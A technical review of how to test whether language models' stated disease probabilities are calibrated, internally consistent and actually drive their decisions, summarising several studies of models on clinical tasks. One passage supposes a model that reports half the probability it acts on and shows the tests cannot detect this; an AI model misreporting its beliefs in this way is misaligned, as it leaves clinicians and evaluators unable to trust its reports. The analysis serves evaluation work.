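Repeating a yes-or-no question measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, which can be very different from the patient's risk. For example, if a model answers "No" for everyone whose probability of heart disease is below 50%, it will answer "No" every time for the 58-year-old woman, whose probability is 30%. Estimating her risk from the share of "Yes" answers would then give zero.

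Asking for the probability several times and averaging the answers is more useful because it reduces random variation. In the heart task, repeated answers to the same case had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 16 for Llama 4 Scout. Averaging five answers would cut Llama 4 Scout's to about 7, but it wouldn't correct probabilities that are consistently too high. Each answer should come from a new conversation, since *From Drift to Coherence* found that a model's beliefs drift at first when it generates a series of answers to the same question.

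Even small changes in the test method can affect the result. You et al. asked Jev the same yes-or-no question through two interfaces, one offering named options and the other returning the probability of a statement. The decisions were nearly identical, but the Brier scores were 0.276 and 0.215. A calibration result therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt and method of reading the answer, and a hospital that changes any of these should repeat the test.

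### The law of iterated expectation

Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% probability of disease when the description omits the patient's sex. If the description adds that the patient is a man, the model says 30%, and if it adds that she is a woman, 20%. Asked for the patient's likely sex, it says that either is equally likely. The law of iterated expectation requires the overall probability to equal the average over the possible groups, weighted by how likely each group is:

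P(ill) = P(man) × P(ill if a man) + P(woman) × P(ill if a woman).

The right-hand side is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 20%, or 25%, but the model gave 20%. That figure could be correct only if every such patient were a woman. The test shows that the four numbers can't all be right, but not which one is wrong.

Yamin and colleagues ran this test on all four of their medical questions. They left one fact out of each description and asked for the overall probability of disease, the probability of each value of the missing fact, and the probability of disease given each value. They divided the gap between the two sides by the stated overall probability and took the median over cases. In the example, the result is 5/20, or 25%. The weights come from the model's own answers, so a model can't fail just because it misestimates how many patients are men.

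For comparison, the researchers in the February study trained random forests, statistical models that average many decision trees, to predict the reference probabilities with and without the missing fact. Separately trained forests also disagree slightly, and their disagreement is a baseline for how much inconsistency to expect from an ordinary predictive model. The language models were usually much less consistent than this baseline, and no model did best on every question.

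Some of the gap may be random variation. If each stated probability has a standard deviation of 10 points, about the average in these tasks, a model whose answers were perfectly consistent on average would still show a typical gap of about 10 points in a single run of the example. Averaging five answers to each question would reduce that gap to about 4 points. Random forests give the same answer every time, so a tester should average the language model's answers before comparing it with a random forest.

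Models that did well on the tests linking probabilities to actions didn't necessarily do well on this one. Yamin and colleagues had expected this, because a decision-maker can base its actions on probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. The model in the example might treat every patient without a recorded sex as having a 20% risk, and choose the right action for that risk. Consistency among the probabilities therefore doesn't show whether the model uses them. It also doesn't show whether they are accurate, since a model that answered 50% to every question about disease would pass this test.

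### Dutch books

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* used similar identities to test earlier models and found systematic deviations that resembled those of people. More recent work measures the inconsistency across a whole set of answers, using a result that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. If someone's stated probabilities break the rules of probability, and they accept bets at odds based on them, another person can choose a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that makes a profit whatever happens.

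In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied this to forecasts of share prices. One model gave a probability of 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor could buy a third of a unit on each small move and sell a third of a unit on the combined event. If either small move happens, the winning bet pays what the bettor owes on the combined event. The bettor keeps the difference in price, which is (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.011 per unit staked.

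The largest guaranteed profit can also be understood without betting, as the smallest adjustment that would make all the probabilities consistent. The size of an adjustment here is the largest change to any single probability. In the example, moving each of the three probabilities by 1.1 percentage points is enough. A profit of 0.20 would mean that at least one probability has to move by 20 points.

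Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, putting each question in a separate session. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Questions that linked two stocks or several days produced more inconsistency. Medicine has many such links, because one disease can cause another and several can share a symptom, but it is unclear whether models would do better or worse on them than on share prices.

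With gpt-oss-120b, asking about all 14 events in one question almost eliminated the inconsistency. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Irrelevant remarks, such as the user mentioning that their phone battery was at 70%, often made the inconsistency worse. A hospital that wants several probabilities about a patient should therefore ask for them together. But the numbers may add up only because they are all in the model's context. A colleague who later asks about one disease separately could get a different answer.

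### Revising a probability after a test result

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models followed it more closely, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. But size hasn't solved the problem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models without reasoning on two artificial tasks, including a version of twenty questions, and found that their probabilities were inconsistent and that they could not reliably calculate simple updates.

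Following Bayes' theorem exactly doesn't always improve performance. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned shortcut, which often led to better results on the subsequent task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong, so exact calculation carries those errors into the answer.

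A hypothetical test result shows how this can happen. A patient has a 20% risk of illness before taking a test that detects 95% of ill patients. The model's estimate of the test's false positive rate is 5%, but the real rate is 20%. After a positive result, applying Bayes' theorem to the model's estimates gives a 83% probability of illness, while the true probability is 54%. A rough answer of 60% would violate Bayes' theorem, given the model's estimates, but would be much closer to the truth.

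### When the ranking is right but the numbers are wrong

Some clinical decisions need only a ranking of patients by risk. If a clinic gives its ten weekly scan appointments to the ten patients at highest risk, halving every probability doesn't change who gets one. The untrained gpt-oss-120b would be useful there, even though its Brier score was no better than that of a constant guess. In the tenth of cases it gave the highest probabilities, the event happened 2.3 times as often as in the whole test set. After training, the ratio was 3.1.

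Decision thresholds apply to the probabilities themselves, so ranking patients by risk isn't enough. With losses of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for a deferral, the model should clear patients below 12.5% and diagnose those above 50%. Using its stated probabilities for the ten invented patients, it clears the four at 10%, one of whom is ill, defers the three at 30%, and diagnoses the three at 80%, one of them wrongly. The total loss is 4 + 1.5 + 1 = 6.5. With the corrected probabilities, the model also defers the first four patients to the cardiologist, and the loss falls to 4.5, although the ranking is the same. *Before the Clinic* (2025) makes the same point about clinicians, who can't set sensible thresholds for action if the risks they receive are consistently too high or too low.

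This fault is often easy to repair. Recalibration uses past patients with known outcomes to map each stated probability to a better one. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) predicted eight diseases from MIMIC-III records with a first-stage model whose Brier scores were initially worse than a constant guess. Recalibration on separate patients reduced the average Brier score from 0.0260 to 0.0223 and the average distance from a smoothed calibration curve from 0.027 to 0.006. In a stroke-screening example in *Spark-to-Paper* (2026), recalibration cut the ECE from 0.184 to 0.015 without changing the ranking. The hospital needs enough confirmed diagnoses of its own to fit the correction, and should refit it when the patients or the model change.

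Recalibration can't repair the model that gives a probability of 20% when the patient's sex is unknown, 30% for men and 20% for women. It changes every 20% to the same new number, so the probability for unknown sex still equals the one for women. The probability for men remains higher, so the average of the two sexes is still above the probability for unknown sex. Yamin and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested the models' actions. Recalibrated probabilities still didn't account for everything the models' choices revealed about the patients.

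The ranking is also unreliable when a model breaks the rules in this way. It may be correct among patients with complete records, but a patient whose record omits their sex ranks level with the women, despite having an average risk of 25% by the model's own figures. If the clinic refers everyone above 22%, a man with a complete record gets an appointment, but he wouldn't get one if the record omitted his sex. Inconsistency therefore matters most where records differ in what they contain, as hospital records usually do.

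Changing the overall figure to 25% would make the numbers consistent but might make them less accurate. If the true risks are 22% for men and 18% for women, the original 20% was correct and the separate figures for men and women were both too high. A hospital should compare the numbers with its patients' outcomes before correcting any of them.

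## Checking whether the action follows from the stated probability

A model can give accurate, consistent probabilities and still choose its actions on some other basis. Yamin and colleagues' basic prompt didn't say how bad each possible outcome would be, so they needed tests that work however a model weighs the outcomes. In their February study they derived two conditions. Sufficiency holds if, among patients with the same stated probability, knowing the action doesn't help predict who is ill. Monotonicity holds if a model's choices shift towards actions suited to illness as its stated probability rises. They later revised the study and changed how they measured both conditions, and the two versions don't always agree.

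### Nearly rational choices

A language model's answers are partly random, so requiring the action with the lowest expected loss every time would be too strict. Yamin and colleagues allow for this by using what economists call perturbed utility maximizers, which are agents that choose better actions more often, but not always.

Write u(a, ill) and u(a, well) for the value of action a when the patient is ill or well. In the examples here, the value is minus the cost. At a probability p of illness, the expected value of the action is

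v_a(p) = p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, well).

Let q_a be the agent's chance of choosing action a. At each p, the agent's chances are the ones that maximize

Σ q_a × v_a(p) − C(q).

The last term, C, is a penalty that depends only on the chances. It is strictly convex, so a blend of two different sets of chances has a lower penalty than the average of their penalties. This favours mixing actions over always choosing the same one, and ensures that exactly one set of chances is best at each p.

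A common choice for the penalty is β Σ q_a ln q_a, where β sets the amount of randomness. The 58-year-old woman has a 30% probability of disease. With the earlier losses of 1 for a wrong diagnosis, 4 for a wrong clearance and 0.5 for deferral, the expected losses are 0.7 for diagnosis, 1.2 for clearance and 0.5 for deferral. With β at 0.5, the agent defers 52% of the time, diagnoses 35% and clears 13%. With β at 0.1, it defers 88% of the time and almost never clears her.

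A tester doesn't need to know u or C, because sufficiency and monotonicity follow for any u and C that stay the same from patient to patient. If a model's outputs break either condition, no fixed u and C can explain its actions as nearly rational choices based on the probabilities it stated.

### Sufficiency

Take all the patients to whom an agent gives the same probability p, and suppose that it really acts on p. The agent chooses action a with the same chance, q_a(p), for every one of them. It can't see who is ill, so

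Pr(a | p, ill) = q_a(p) = Pr(a | p, well).

If the stated probability p fixes the chance of each action, then among patients with the same p, an action is equally likely for the ill and the healthy. Knowing the action therefore doesn't help to tell them apart, so Pr(ill | p, a) = Pr(ill | p), a condition called sufficiency. The proof assumes nothing else about how the agent chooses, so it also covers agents that are averse to risk or that exaggerate small probabilities, as people often do, and neither habit could explain a failure of the condition.

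Now suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of disease, diagnoses 40 of them and clears the other 60.

| Action | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Clear | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The stated probability is perfectly calibrated. But if the actions had followed from it, about 12 of the diagnosed patients and 18 of the cleared ones would be ill. Instead, diagnosed patients are three times as likely to be ill as cleared ones. Something in the descriptions influenced the model's actions and helps distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, but the stated probability doesn't reflect it.

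Patients can benefit when a model's action departs from its stated probability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, split the loss from a decision into the part due to a wrong stated probability and the part due to an action that departs from it. The second part can be negative. Suppose a false diagnosis has a loss of 1, a missed one has a loss of 4, and the model cannot defer. A stated 30% then calls for diagnosing all 100 patients. For the 60 whose real risk is 17%, however, diagnosis has an expected loss of 0.83 each and clearance only 0.67. The wrong probability therefore adds 0.17 to the expected loss for each of these patients, and clearing them despite it removes the same amount.

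Passing the test doesn't show skill either. If the model had randomly chosen which 40 patients to diagnose, about 12 of them would have been ill and it would still have passed.

Yamin and colleagues measure failures with conditional mutual information, which is the average amount that learning the action reduces uncertainty about the illness when the stated probability is already known:

I(action; illness | p) = Σ Pr(p, a, s) × ln [ Pr(a, s | p) / (Pr(a | p) × Pr(s | p)) ],

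where s is the patient's true state, ill or well. The ratio compares how often an action and a state occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If sufficiency holds, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and so is the total. In the example the total is 0.063. The uncertainty before learning the action, on the same scale, is 0.611, so the action removes about a tenth of it.

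In practice, few patients share exactly the same stated probability, so the researchers used a nearest-neighbour method, which estimates the ratios around each case from the three most similar cases.

The revised study adds a measure that is easier to interpret. The researchers trained one random forest to predict illness from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from the probability and the action together, then compared their errors on patients not used in training. They limited the trees to six levels so that the forests couldn't memorize the training cases. If the action adds nothing to the stated probability, the second forest should predict illness no better than the first.

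### How far the actions departed from the probabilities

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. The table gives the conditional mutual information for each, and every 95% confidence interval lies above zero.

| Task | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Infant crying | 0.190 | 0.223 | 0.175 | 0.422 |
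| Childhood fever | 0.094 | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.329 |
| Diabetes | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.270 |

Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.27 over the four tasks, more than twice any other model's average. But on heart disease it did about as well as DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning. More reasoning lowered GPT-5's score on every task except diabetes.

The low diabetes score for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning may not reflect good performance. A model that makes the same choice for every patient passes automatically, because its action carries no information. A model that made one choice for 99% of patients and another for the other 1% couldn't score above 0.056. Yamin and colleagues found that some of these models almost always deferred on some tasks, so testers should report how often the model chose each action alongside the test result.

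With the random forests, knowing the action improved the prediction of illness by an average of 16.3% for heart disease and 2.1% for fever. The confidence intervals are wide, so small differences between models mean little. The two measures also differ on which task is worse, since the averages in the table are 0.09 for heart disease and 0.19 for fever. The February version had a third measure, which checked how much a patient's true state helped to predict the model's action. The average improvement was 7% for heart disease and 12% for fever.

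The disagreement is largest for Llama on infant crying, which has the highest score in the table. In the February prediction test, the patient's state improved the prediction of Llama's action by only 0.6%, and the interval included zero. That test found a clear improvement for only 12 of the 16 combinations. It is therefore safer to conclude that most of the models' actions carried some information missing from their stated probabilities than to rank the models or tasks by how much information was missing.

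Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. Replacing every 30% with 40% would leave the same patients grouped together, so the actions would be exactly as informative within the group as before. Yamin and colleagues checked this by recalibrating the probabilities with isotonic regression, which never reverses the order of two probabilities but can merge neighbouring ones. The scores rose in 15 of the 16 combinations, including from 0.075 to 0.330 for GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease. Merging probably accounts for part of the rise. If patients at 25% and 35% all end up at 30%, the recalibrated probability no longer separates them, but the model's action might still differ between them.

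### Monotonicity

Sufficiency concerns patients with the same stated probability, while monotonicity concerns how the model's choices change as that probability changes. A model that diagnosed low-risk patients and cleared high-risk ones at random could pass the sufficiency test, but its choices should also shift from clearing patients towards diagnosing them as the stated probability rises.

For each action, let d_a = u(a, ill) − u(a, well), the extra value of the action when the patient is ill. With the costs used above, d is 1 for diagnosis, −4 for clearance and 0 for deferral. When there are only two possible states, ill and well, a nearly rational agent's average score,

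m(p) = Σ q_a(p) × d_a,

can never fall as p rises.

The proof compares the agent's chances at two probabilities, p and a higher p′. At p, the chances q are at least as good as q′, and at p′, the chances q′ are at least as good as q. Adding the two inequalities cancels the penalties, leaving

(p′ − p) × (m(p′) − m(p)) ≥ 0.

Since p′ is higher than p, m(p′) must be at least m(p). The penalty is strictly convex, so the average must rise whenever the chances change.

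A tester who doesn't know the costs doesn't know d either, so must look for any set of scores that makes the average rise. Yamin and colleagues sort the stated probabilities into bins, rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and use linear programming to find the scores that make the smallest rise between neighbouring bins as large as possible, skipping steps where the shares don't change. This smallest rise is the margin. If it is positive, some set of scores makes the average rise at every remaining step. If it is negative, every set makes the average fall somewhere.

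The table shows an invented model with three bins. The last column uses the best scores, which are 1 for diagnosis, 0 for clearance and 0.64 for deferral.

| Stated probability | Diagnose | Clear | Defer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

Deferral rises from 20% to 60% and then falls to 30%, as expected for an action that is best in the middle, and the condition still holds. The average score rises at each step by the margin, about 0.31. We can't infer the model's costs from the best score for deferral, because any value from 0 to 1 would also make the average rise at both steps.

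Three bins are enough to illustrate the test but too few to run it. With three actions and only two steps between bins, there are always some scores for which the average doesn't fall at either step, so a model can fail only if there are at least four bins. Suppose a model mostly clears patients in the lowest bin, mostly diagnoses those in the second, mostly defers those in the third, and takes each action in the highest bin as often as in the lowest. The average score would end where it began, so no scores could make it rise at every step.

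The search also accepts scores that make no medical sense. A model that cleared more patients and diagnosed fewer as its stated probability of illness rose would pass, because the search could score clearance as the better action for ill patients. The general theory allows this, but a hospital can make the test stricter by requiring diagnosis to score higher than clearance when the patient is ill.

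Nine of the 16 combinations of model and task had a margin clearly above zero. Six had confidence intervals that reached zero, so the data don't show whether those models' choices shift in a consistent direction. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever violated the condition.

The February version used a stricter test that compared two actions at a time. For example, among patients whom the model either diagnosed or deferred, the share diagnosed had to rise with the stated probability. The invented model above fails this test because that share falls from 20% in the low bin to 14% in the middle one. Agents with the logarithmic penalty described earlier pass the test, but other nearly rational agents can fail it.

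GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations of the pairwise rule on any task. DeepSeek R1 broke the rule in 30% of the comparisons between deferral and clearance for both heart disease and fever. Llama broke it in half of the comparisons between diagnosis and clearance for diabetes. This is more worrying because it means that patients with a higher stated probability were sometimes less likely to be diagnosed. Most of the other violations involved deferral.

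### What the outputs alone can establish

A nearly rational agent that acts on its stated probabilities will meet both conditions. The revised study also proves that if a model's outputs meet both conditions, one can construct a nearly rational agent that acts on exactly those stated probabilities and produces the same combinations of probability, action and illness, in the same proportions.

The new agent is built to choose each action as often as the model did at each stated probability. A theorem of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar guarantees that, if these choices are monotone, some convex penalty makes them optimal. The penalty may be flat in places, which slightly relaxes the earlier definition. Sufficiency ensures that the agent can match the data even though it draws its actions without knowing who is ill. Since the agent and the model produce identical data, no further test of stated probabilities,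 actions and outcomes could tell them apart. The two conditions therefore capture everything these three quantities can show about whether the actions follow from the probabilities.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that a model acts on the probability it states. Suppose a model always states half the probability it acts on. It treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, so it diagnoses when the probability it acts on is at least 50%, that is, when it states at least 25%. Patients with the same stated probability still have the same chance of each action, and diagnoses still become more common as the stated probability rises, so the model passes. To the tester, it looks like a model that acts on the probabilities it states and treats a missed disease as three times as bad as a false alarm.

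Checking calibration might not expose the misreporting either. If a model states half the probability it acts on, and the probability it acts on is twice the true risk, the stated probability is exactly right. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can refute the claim that a stated probability is the one the model acts on, but can't confirm it.

A model can pass these tests and still make unacceptable choices, because the tests allow any weighting of outcomes, including ones no hospital would choose. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often describe their uncertainty accurately but act as if errors hardly matter, even when the prompt sets severe penalties. Such a model could meet both conditions perfectly.

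Prompts that state how bad each error is fix the threshold for diagnosis, so the theorem doesn't apply to the evidence they provide. If the prompt says that both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, but the model that halves its probabilities when reporting them will diagnose patients for whom it reports only 30%. The tester would then know that something was wrong, but not whether the model had misreported the probability or ignored what the prompt said about the errors.

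### Noise, varying costs and small samples

The tests assume that a model states exactly the probability it acts on. If its reports are noisy, it can fail without deliberately misreporting. Suppose a model correctly acts on a probability of 20% for half of a group of patients and 40% for the other half, but random variation leads it to state 30% for everyone. If it diagnoses the patients at 40% and clears those at 20%, the conditional mutual information is 0.024. This is about a third of the lower scores for heart disease and more than GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored on diabetes. Repeated answers about the same patient typically varied by about 10 points, so noise of this size is realistic, but it can't account for the largest scores.

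Part of this variation comes from the text a model writes before it answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, sampled several pieces of reasoning about each case from two models, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each one. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the answers. When a tester asks for the probability and the action in separate conversations, the model may reason differently in each. The stated 30% could accurately reflect the reasoning in one conversation, while the action follows from reasoning in the other that pointed to 45%.

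The February results count each of the five repetitions as a separate case, so they still include this noise. In the May study, Yamin and colleagues tried adding artificial noise to the probabilities and averaging the five answers. Neither changed the costs they inferred from the models' choices by more than a few per cent, which is reassuring about those costs. They didn't report how averaging affects sufficiency.

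Smolin and Wilder come closer to an answer by testing sufficiency against a single underlying probability for each case, inferred from 16 different answers, instead of one stated number. Their measure multiplies the share of cases with a positive decision, the share without one, and the difference in how often the condition occurs in the two groups. It then divides the result by how common the condition is. The earlier example of 100 patients would score 27%. The most capable of the nine models averaged less than 5% on kidney disease and on two non-medical tasks.

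That result suggests that much of the apparent failure in strong models comes from using one noisy number. It isn't conclusive, because the inferred probability is calculated from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested. The probability may therefore already include some of the decision's extra information, which would make the test easier to pass. The models are also newer, and possibly better, than the ones Yamin and colleagues used, which might explain part of the improvement.

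Sun and colleagues tested whether mismatches between a model's action and its stated probability arise because the model acts on a different probability or because it has difficulty applying the costs. They used artificial problems with stated costs, and in one experiment they also included the probability in the prompt. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning then reliably chose the action that the probability implied. So when its action doesn't match the probability it stated in a separate conversation, it probably acted on a different probability. Without reasoning, it chose the implied action only 87% to 90% of the time, so some of its errors came from applying the costs.

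It is harder to rule out that the model weighs errors differently for different patients. In the example of 100 patients, suppose the 40 diagnosed patients are all over 70 and the 60 cleared ones are all younger. The model might act on a stated probability of 30% for everyone, but treat a missed disease as four times as bad as a false alarm in the older group and twice as bad in the younger one. The thresholds for diagnosis are then 20% and 33%, so it diagnoses the older patients and clears the younger ones. If 30% is too low for the older patients and too high for the younger ones, the result is the same table that failed the sufficiency test, even though every action followed from the stated probability.

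This can happen only if the probabilities are wrong for at least one of the groups. If the true risk were 30% at every age, diagnosing by age would not help identify who was ill. A tester can therefore check calibration separately for older and younger patients, and repeat the sufficiency test within each age group.

The February version addressed the objection by adding all the facts in the patient's description to its prediction test. Knowing whether the patient was ill still improved the prediction of the action in 12 of the 16 combinations, which Yamin and colleagues interpreted as inconsistency that the description couldn't explain. But the models received only the description, so once a prediction takes full account of it, the true state can't help to predict any model's action, coherent or not. The improvement more likely means that the statistical model hadn't captured everything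 in the description. The check therefore doesn't settle the question of varying costs.

Small samples are a problem because testing sufficiency means comparing patients with similar stated probabilities, and a sample of 200 contains few patients in each such group. Suppose the model diagnoses four patients in a group of ten, two of whom are ill, and clears the other six, one of whom is ill. This is the same pattern as in the example of 100, but in a group of ten, a split at least this favourable to the model would happen by chance a third of the time. In a simple version of the test that sorted 200 patients into ten groups, with three possible actions, chance alone would produce an average score of about 0.05. The nearest-neighbour method behaves differently, but the comparison suggests caution in interpreting the lowest scores in the table.

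Some of the scores look too high to be correct. The heart cases were spread evenly over the range of reference probabilities, so many outcomes would remain uncertain even after a perfect reading of the descriptions, and no action based on them could score more than about 0.19. The recalibrated score for GPT-5 with high reasoning is 0.330, well above this limit, so the method must have overstated the information in the action. Five of the original scores for the other tasks are also above 0.19, but those cases may have been spread differently, which would change the limit.

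One plausible cause is that each patient appears five times, with the same diagnosis and usually similar answers, so a case's nearest neighbours are often repeats of the same patient. A coincidence of action and illness in one patient can then look like a pattern across several. Confidence intervals show how precise a score is but don't correct this bias.

The random forests avoid most of the problem because they predict outcomes for patients they haven't seen, so fitting coincidences in the training data doesn't help them. Their results are the better evidence that actions carry extra information, despite the wide intervals. A hospital repeating the nearest-neighbour test could average the five stated probabilities for each patient, then repeatedly shuffle the diagnoses among patients with similar averages and recalculate the score. The shuffled scores show what chance produces in a sample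 of that size, and only a real score well above them would count as a failure.

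## Changing the wording and the stakes

A model can pass the tests of sufficiency and monotonicity with one pair of prompts and still behave differently when someone rewords them. One clinician might ask whether a patient is worth screening, and another might ask whether the model would bet on her being ill. If both questions imply the same stakes, they should get the same answer. When they don't, the model has either estimated a different risk or applied a different threshold to the same estimate. A tester can tell which by keeping the patient's description fixed, changing only the wording or the stakes, and checking the probability and the action separately.

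### Announcing how the probability will be scored

In their February study, Yamin and colleagues asked for each probability with a plain prompt and with one that began with a notice that squared error would determine the score. Squared error rewards an honest probability, so the notice is no reason to change the answer. The table shows averages over the four medical tasks, in percentage points. The spread is the standard deviation of repeated answers to the plain prompt, and the gap is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between answers to the two prompts.

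| Model | Spread | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 |

Only Llama 4 Scout seems to have reacted to the notice, and noise could explain a good part of its 21.8-point change. Two noisy answers would differ even if the notice had no effect. If each has a standard deviation of 9.7 points, the typical gap between them is √2 times as large, or about 14 points. The shift was clearest on diabetes, where Llama's repeated answers varied by only 4 points but the notice moved them by 25. On heart disease, its repeated answers varied so much that noise alone would give a gap of about 22.5 points, close to the 24 observed.

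For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the reported gap between two independent answers is smaller than the spread of either, when it should be at least as large. Yamin and colleagues probably calculated the two columns in different ways, so it is hard to say how stable the better models were. They appear to have been much more stable than Llama.

The appendix includes a prompt that would make a useful control. Its notice gives the scoring rule as absolute error instead of squared error, and under that rule an honest probability no longer gets the best expected score. If a model's actual estimate is that the 58-year-old woman has a 30% chance of heart disease, its best answer would be 0%. A model that follows the scoring rule should therefore change its answer under this notice but not under the squared-error notice. A model that changes its answer under both is probably just reacting to the extra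 text.

### The same decision in three wordings

Smolin and Wilder tested a screening decision using changes of wording that are more natural in a clinic than mentioning a scoring rule. They took 500 patients from a US health survey and described each with facts such as age, sex, weight, smoking, diabetes and blood pressure. They put 16 separate questions about chronic kidney disease to nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. In every question, they told the model to give its reasoning before its answer.

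Three of the questions concern the probability. They ask for a number, a choice from five ranges of probability, and a choice from five phrases between "very unlikely" and "very likely". Another asks whether to screen the patient, without mentioning costs. The remaining 12 are four decisions, each in three wordings:

- screen if the probability of disease is at least a given threshold;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs r times as much as screening a healthy patient;
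- accept or decline a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

The three wordings describe the same decision when the threshold is 1/(r + 1). For example, r = 2 gives a threshold of 33.3%. A patient with a 40% probability of disease is above it, so under the first wording the model should screen her. Under the second, leaving her unscreened has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, while screening her has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The bet in the third has an expected gain of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, so the model should accept it. At the threshold, the two expected losses are equal and the bet's expected gain is zero. The other values of r were 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

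### Fitting one hidden belief to sixteen answers

If a model holds a single belief about each patient, one number should be enough to predict all its answers about that patient. Smolin and Wilder treat this number, z, as hidden, and estimate it from the answers. They assume that the stated probability varies randomly around z, which puts z on the scale of a probability. For each yes-or-no question, they assume that the chance q of a "yes" rises with z:

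ln[q / (1 − q)] = a + b × ln[z / (1 − z)], with b above zero.

Each question has its own a and b, which are the same for every patient. Together they give the threshold the model acts on, the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A larger b makes the model switch more sharply between answers at that threshold. If the threshold is 20% and b is 2, the model would say "yes" to 75% of patients for whom its hidden belief is 30% and to 16% of those for whom it is 10%. If b is 6, the figures would be 96% and less than 1%.

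These restrictions give the test its force. In the blog post *Do LLMs have beliefs*, Wilder argues that any behaviour can be made to look rational by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. A sufficiently flexible formula could likewise encode 16 unrelated answers in one number. Smolin and Wilder allow only a smooth rise, so a model that screened patients at low and high values of z but not in between would fit badly. They also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number for each patient, but neither improved the predictions, which suggests that the simple version wasn't missing much.

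They fitted the formula to about 320 patients per model, used 80 more to decide when to stop fitting, and tested it on the remaining 100. For each test patient, they estimated z from the three probability answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. The main measure was concordance, which, like the AUROC, measures how well the predictions rank the patients. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 across kidney disease and two non-medical tasks (a party game with hidden roles and forecasts of social science experiments). The predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers, while weaker models did much worse.

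When Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the three wordings, it predicted the best models' decisions in the third almost as well. The same was true when they fitted it on two subjects and tested it on the third.

Few hospitals would ask a model 16 questions about every patient, so it matters how much one can learn from a single stated probability. For the best models, it had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, measured as improvement over guessing. If the full set of answers gave a concordance of 0.95 and the probability alone gave 0.91, the improvements over a guessing score of 0.5 would be 0.45 and 0.41, and the share would be 0.41/0.45, or 91%. This is the best evidence so far that asking a strong model for a probability is a reasonable way to learn what its decisions depend on. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide.

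None of this shows that the hidden belief is medically sound. A model that based all 16 answers on the patient's age would be very predictable, because one number would determine them all, but it would be wrong about young patients with diabetes and high blood pressure.

### When the threshold moves with the wording

Concordance compares patients within one question, so it can be perfect even if the model doesn't apply the threshold given in that question. If a prompt sets the screening threshold at 20% and the model screens only patients above 50%, it still puts the patients in the right order but gives the wrong recommendation for every patient between 20% and 50%.

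Smolin and Wilder compared the fitted thresholds with the ones given in the prompts. Of the three models they show, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models' thresholds also changed with the wording, and were often higher for accepting a bet than for taking the equivalent action. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

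The higher threshold may reflect caution about losing a bet. Someone who dislikes risk can reasonably decline a bet with a small positive expected gain, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether the framing effects are irrational. But the model is advising on a patient whose risk is the same in every wording. If it recommends screening above 33% when told the costs but accepts the equivalent bet only above 50%, its advice for a patient at 40% risk depends on which question it is asked.

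The smooth relationship between z and the answers suggests that weaker models distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but not on the scale of a probability. They don't seem to convert this distinction consistently into a number or a decision. For these models, a tester can't learn the threshold from the prompt and has to measure it separately for each wording.

A model's answers also vary with the reasoning it writes before giving them. This reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case, in tests of Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 with 30 cases per subject, five pieces of reasoning per case and five answers after each. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. They could generally predict a decision better from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from probabilities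 that followed different reasoning about the same case. So it is better for a clinician who wants the probability behind a recommendation to ask in the same conversation than in a new one.

### Separating a shifted probability from a misapplied cost

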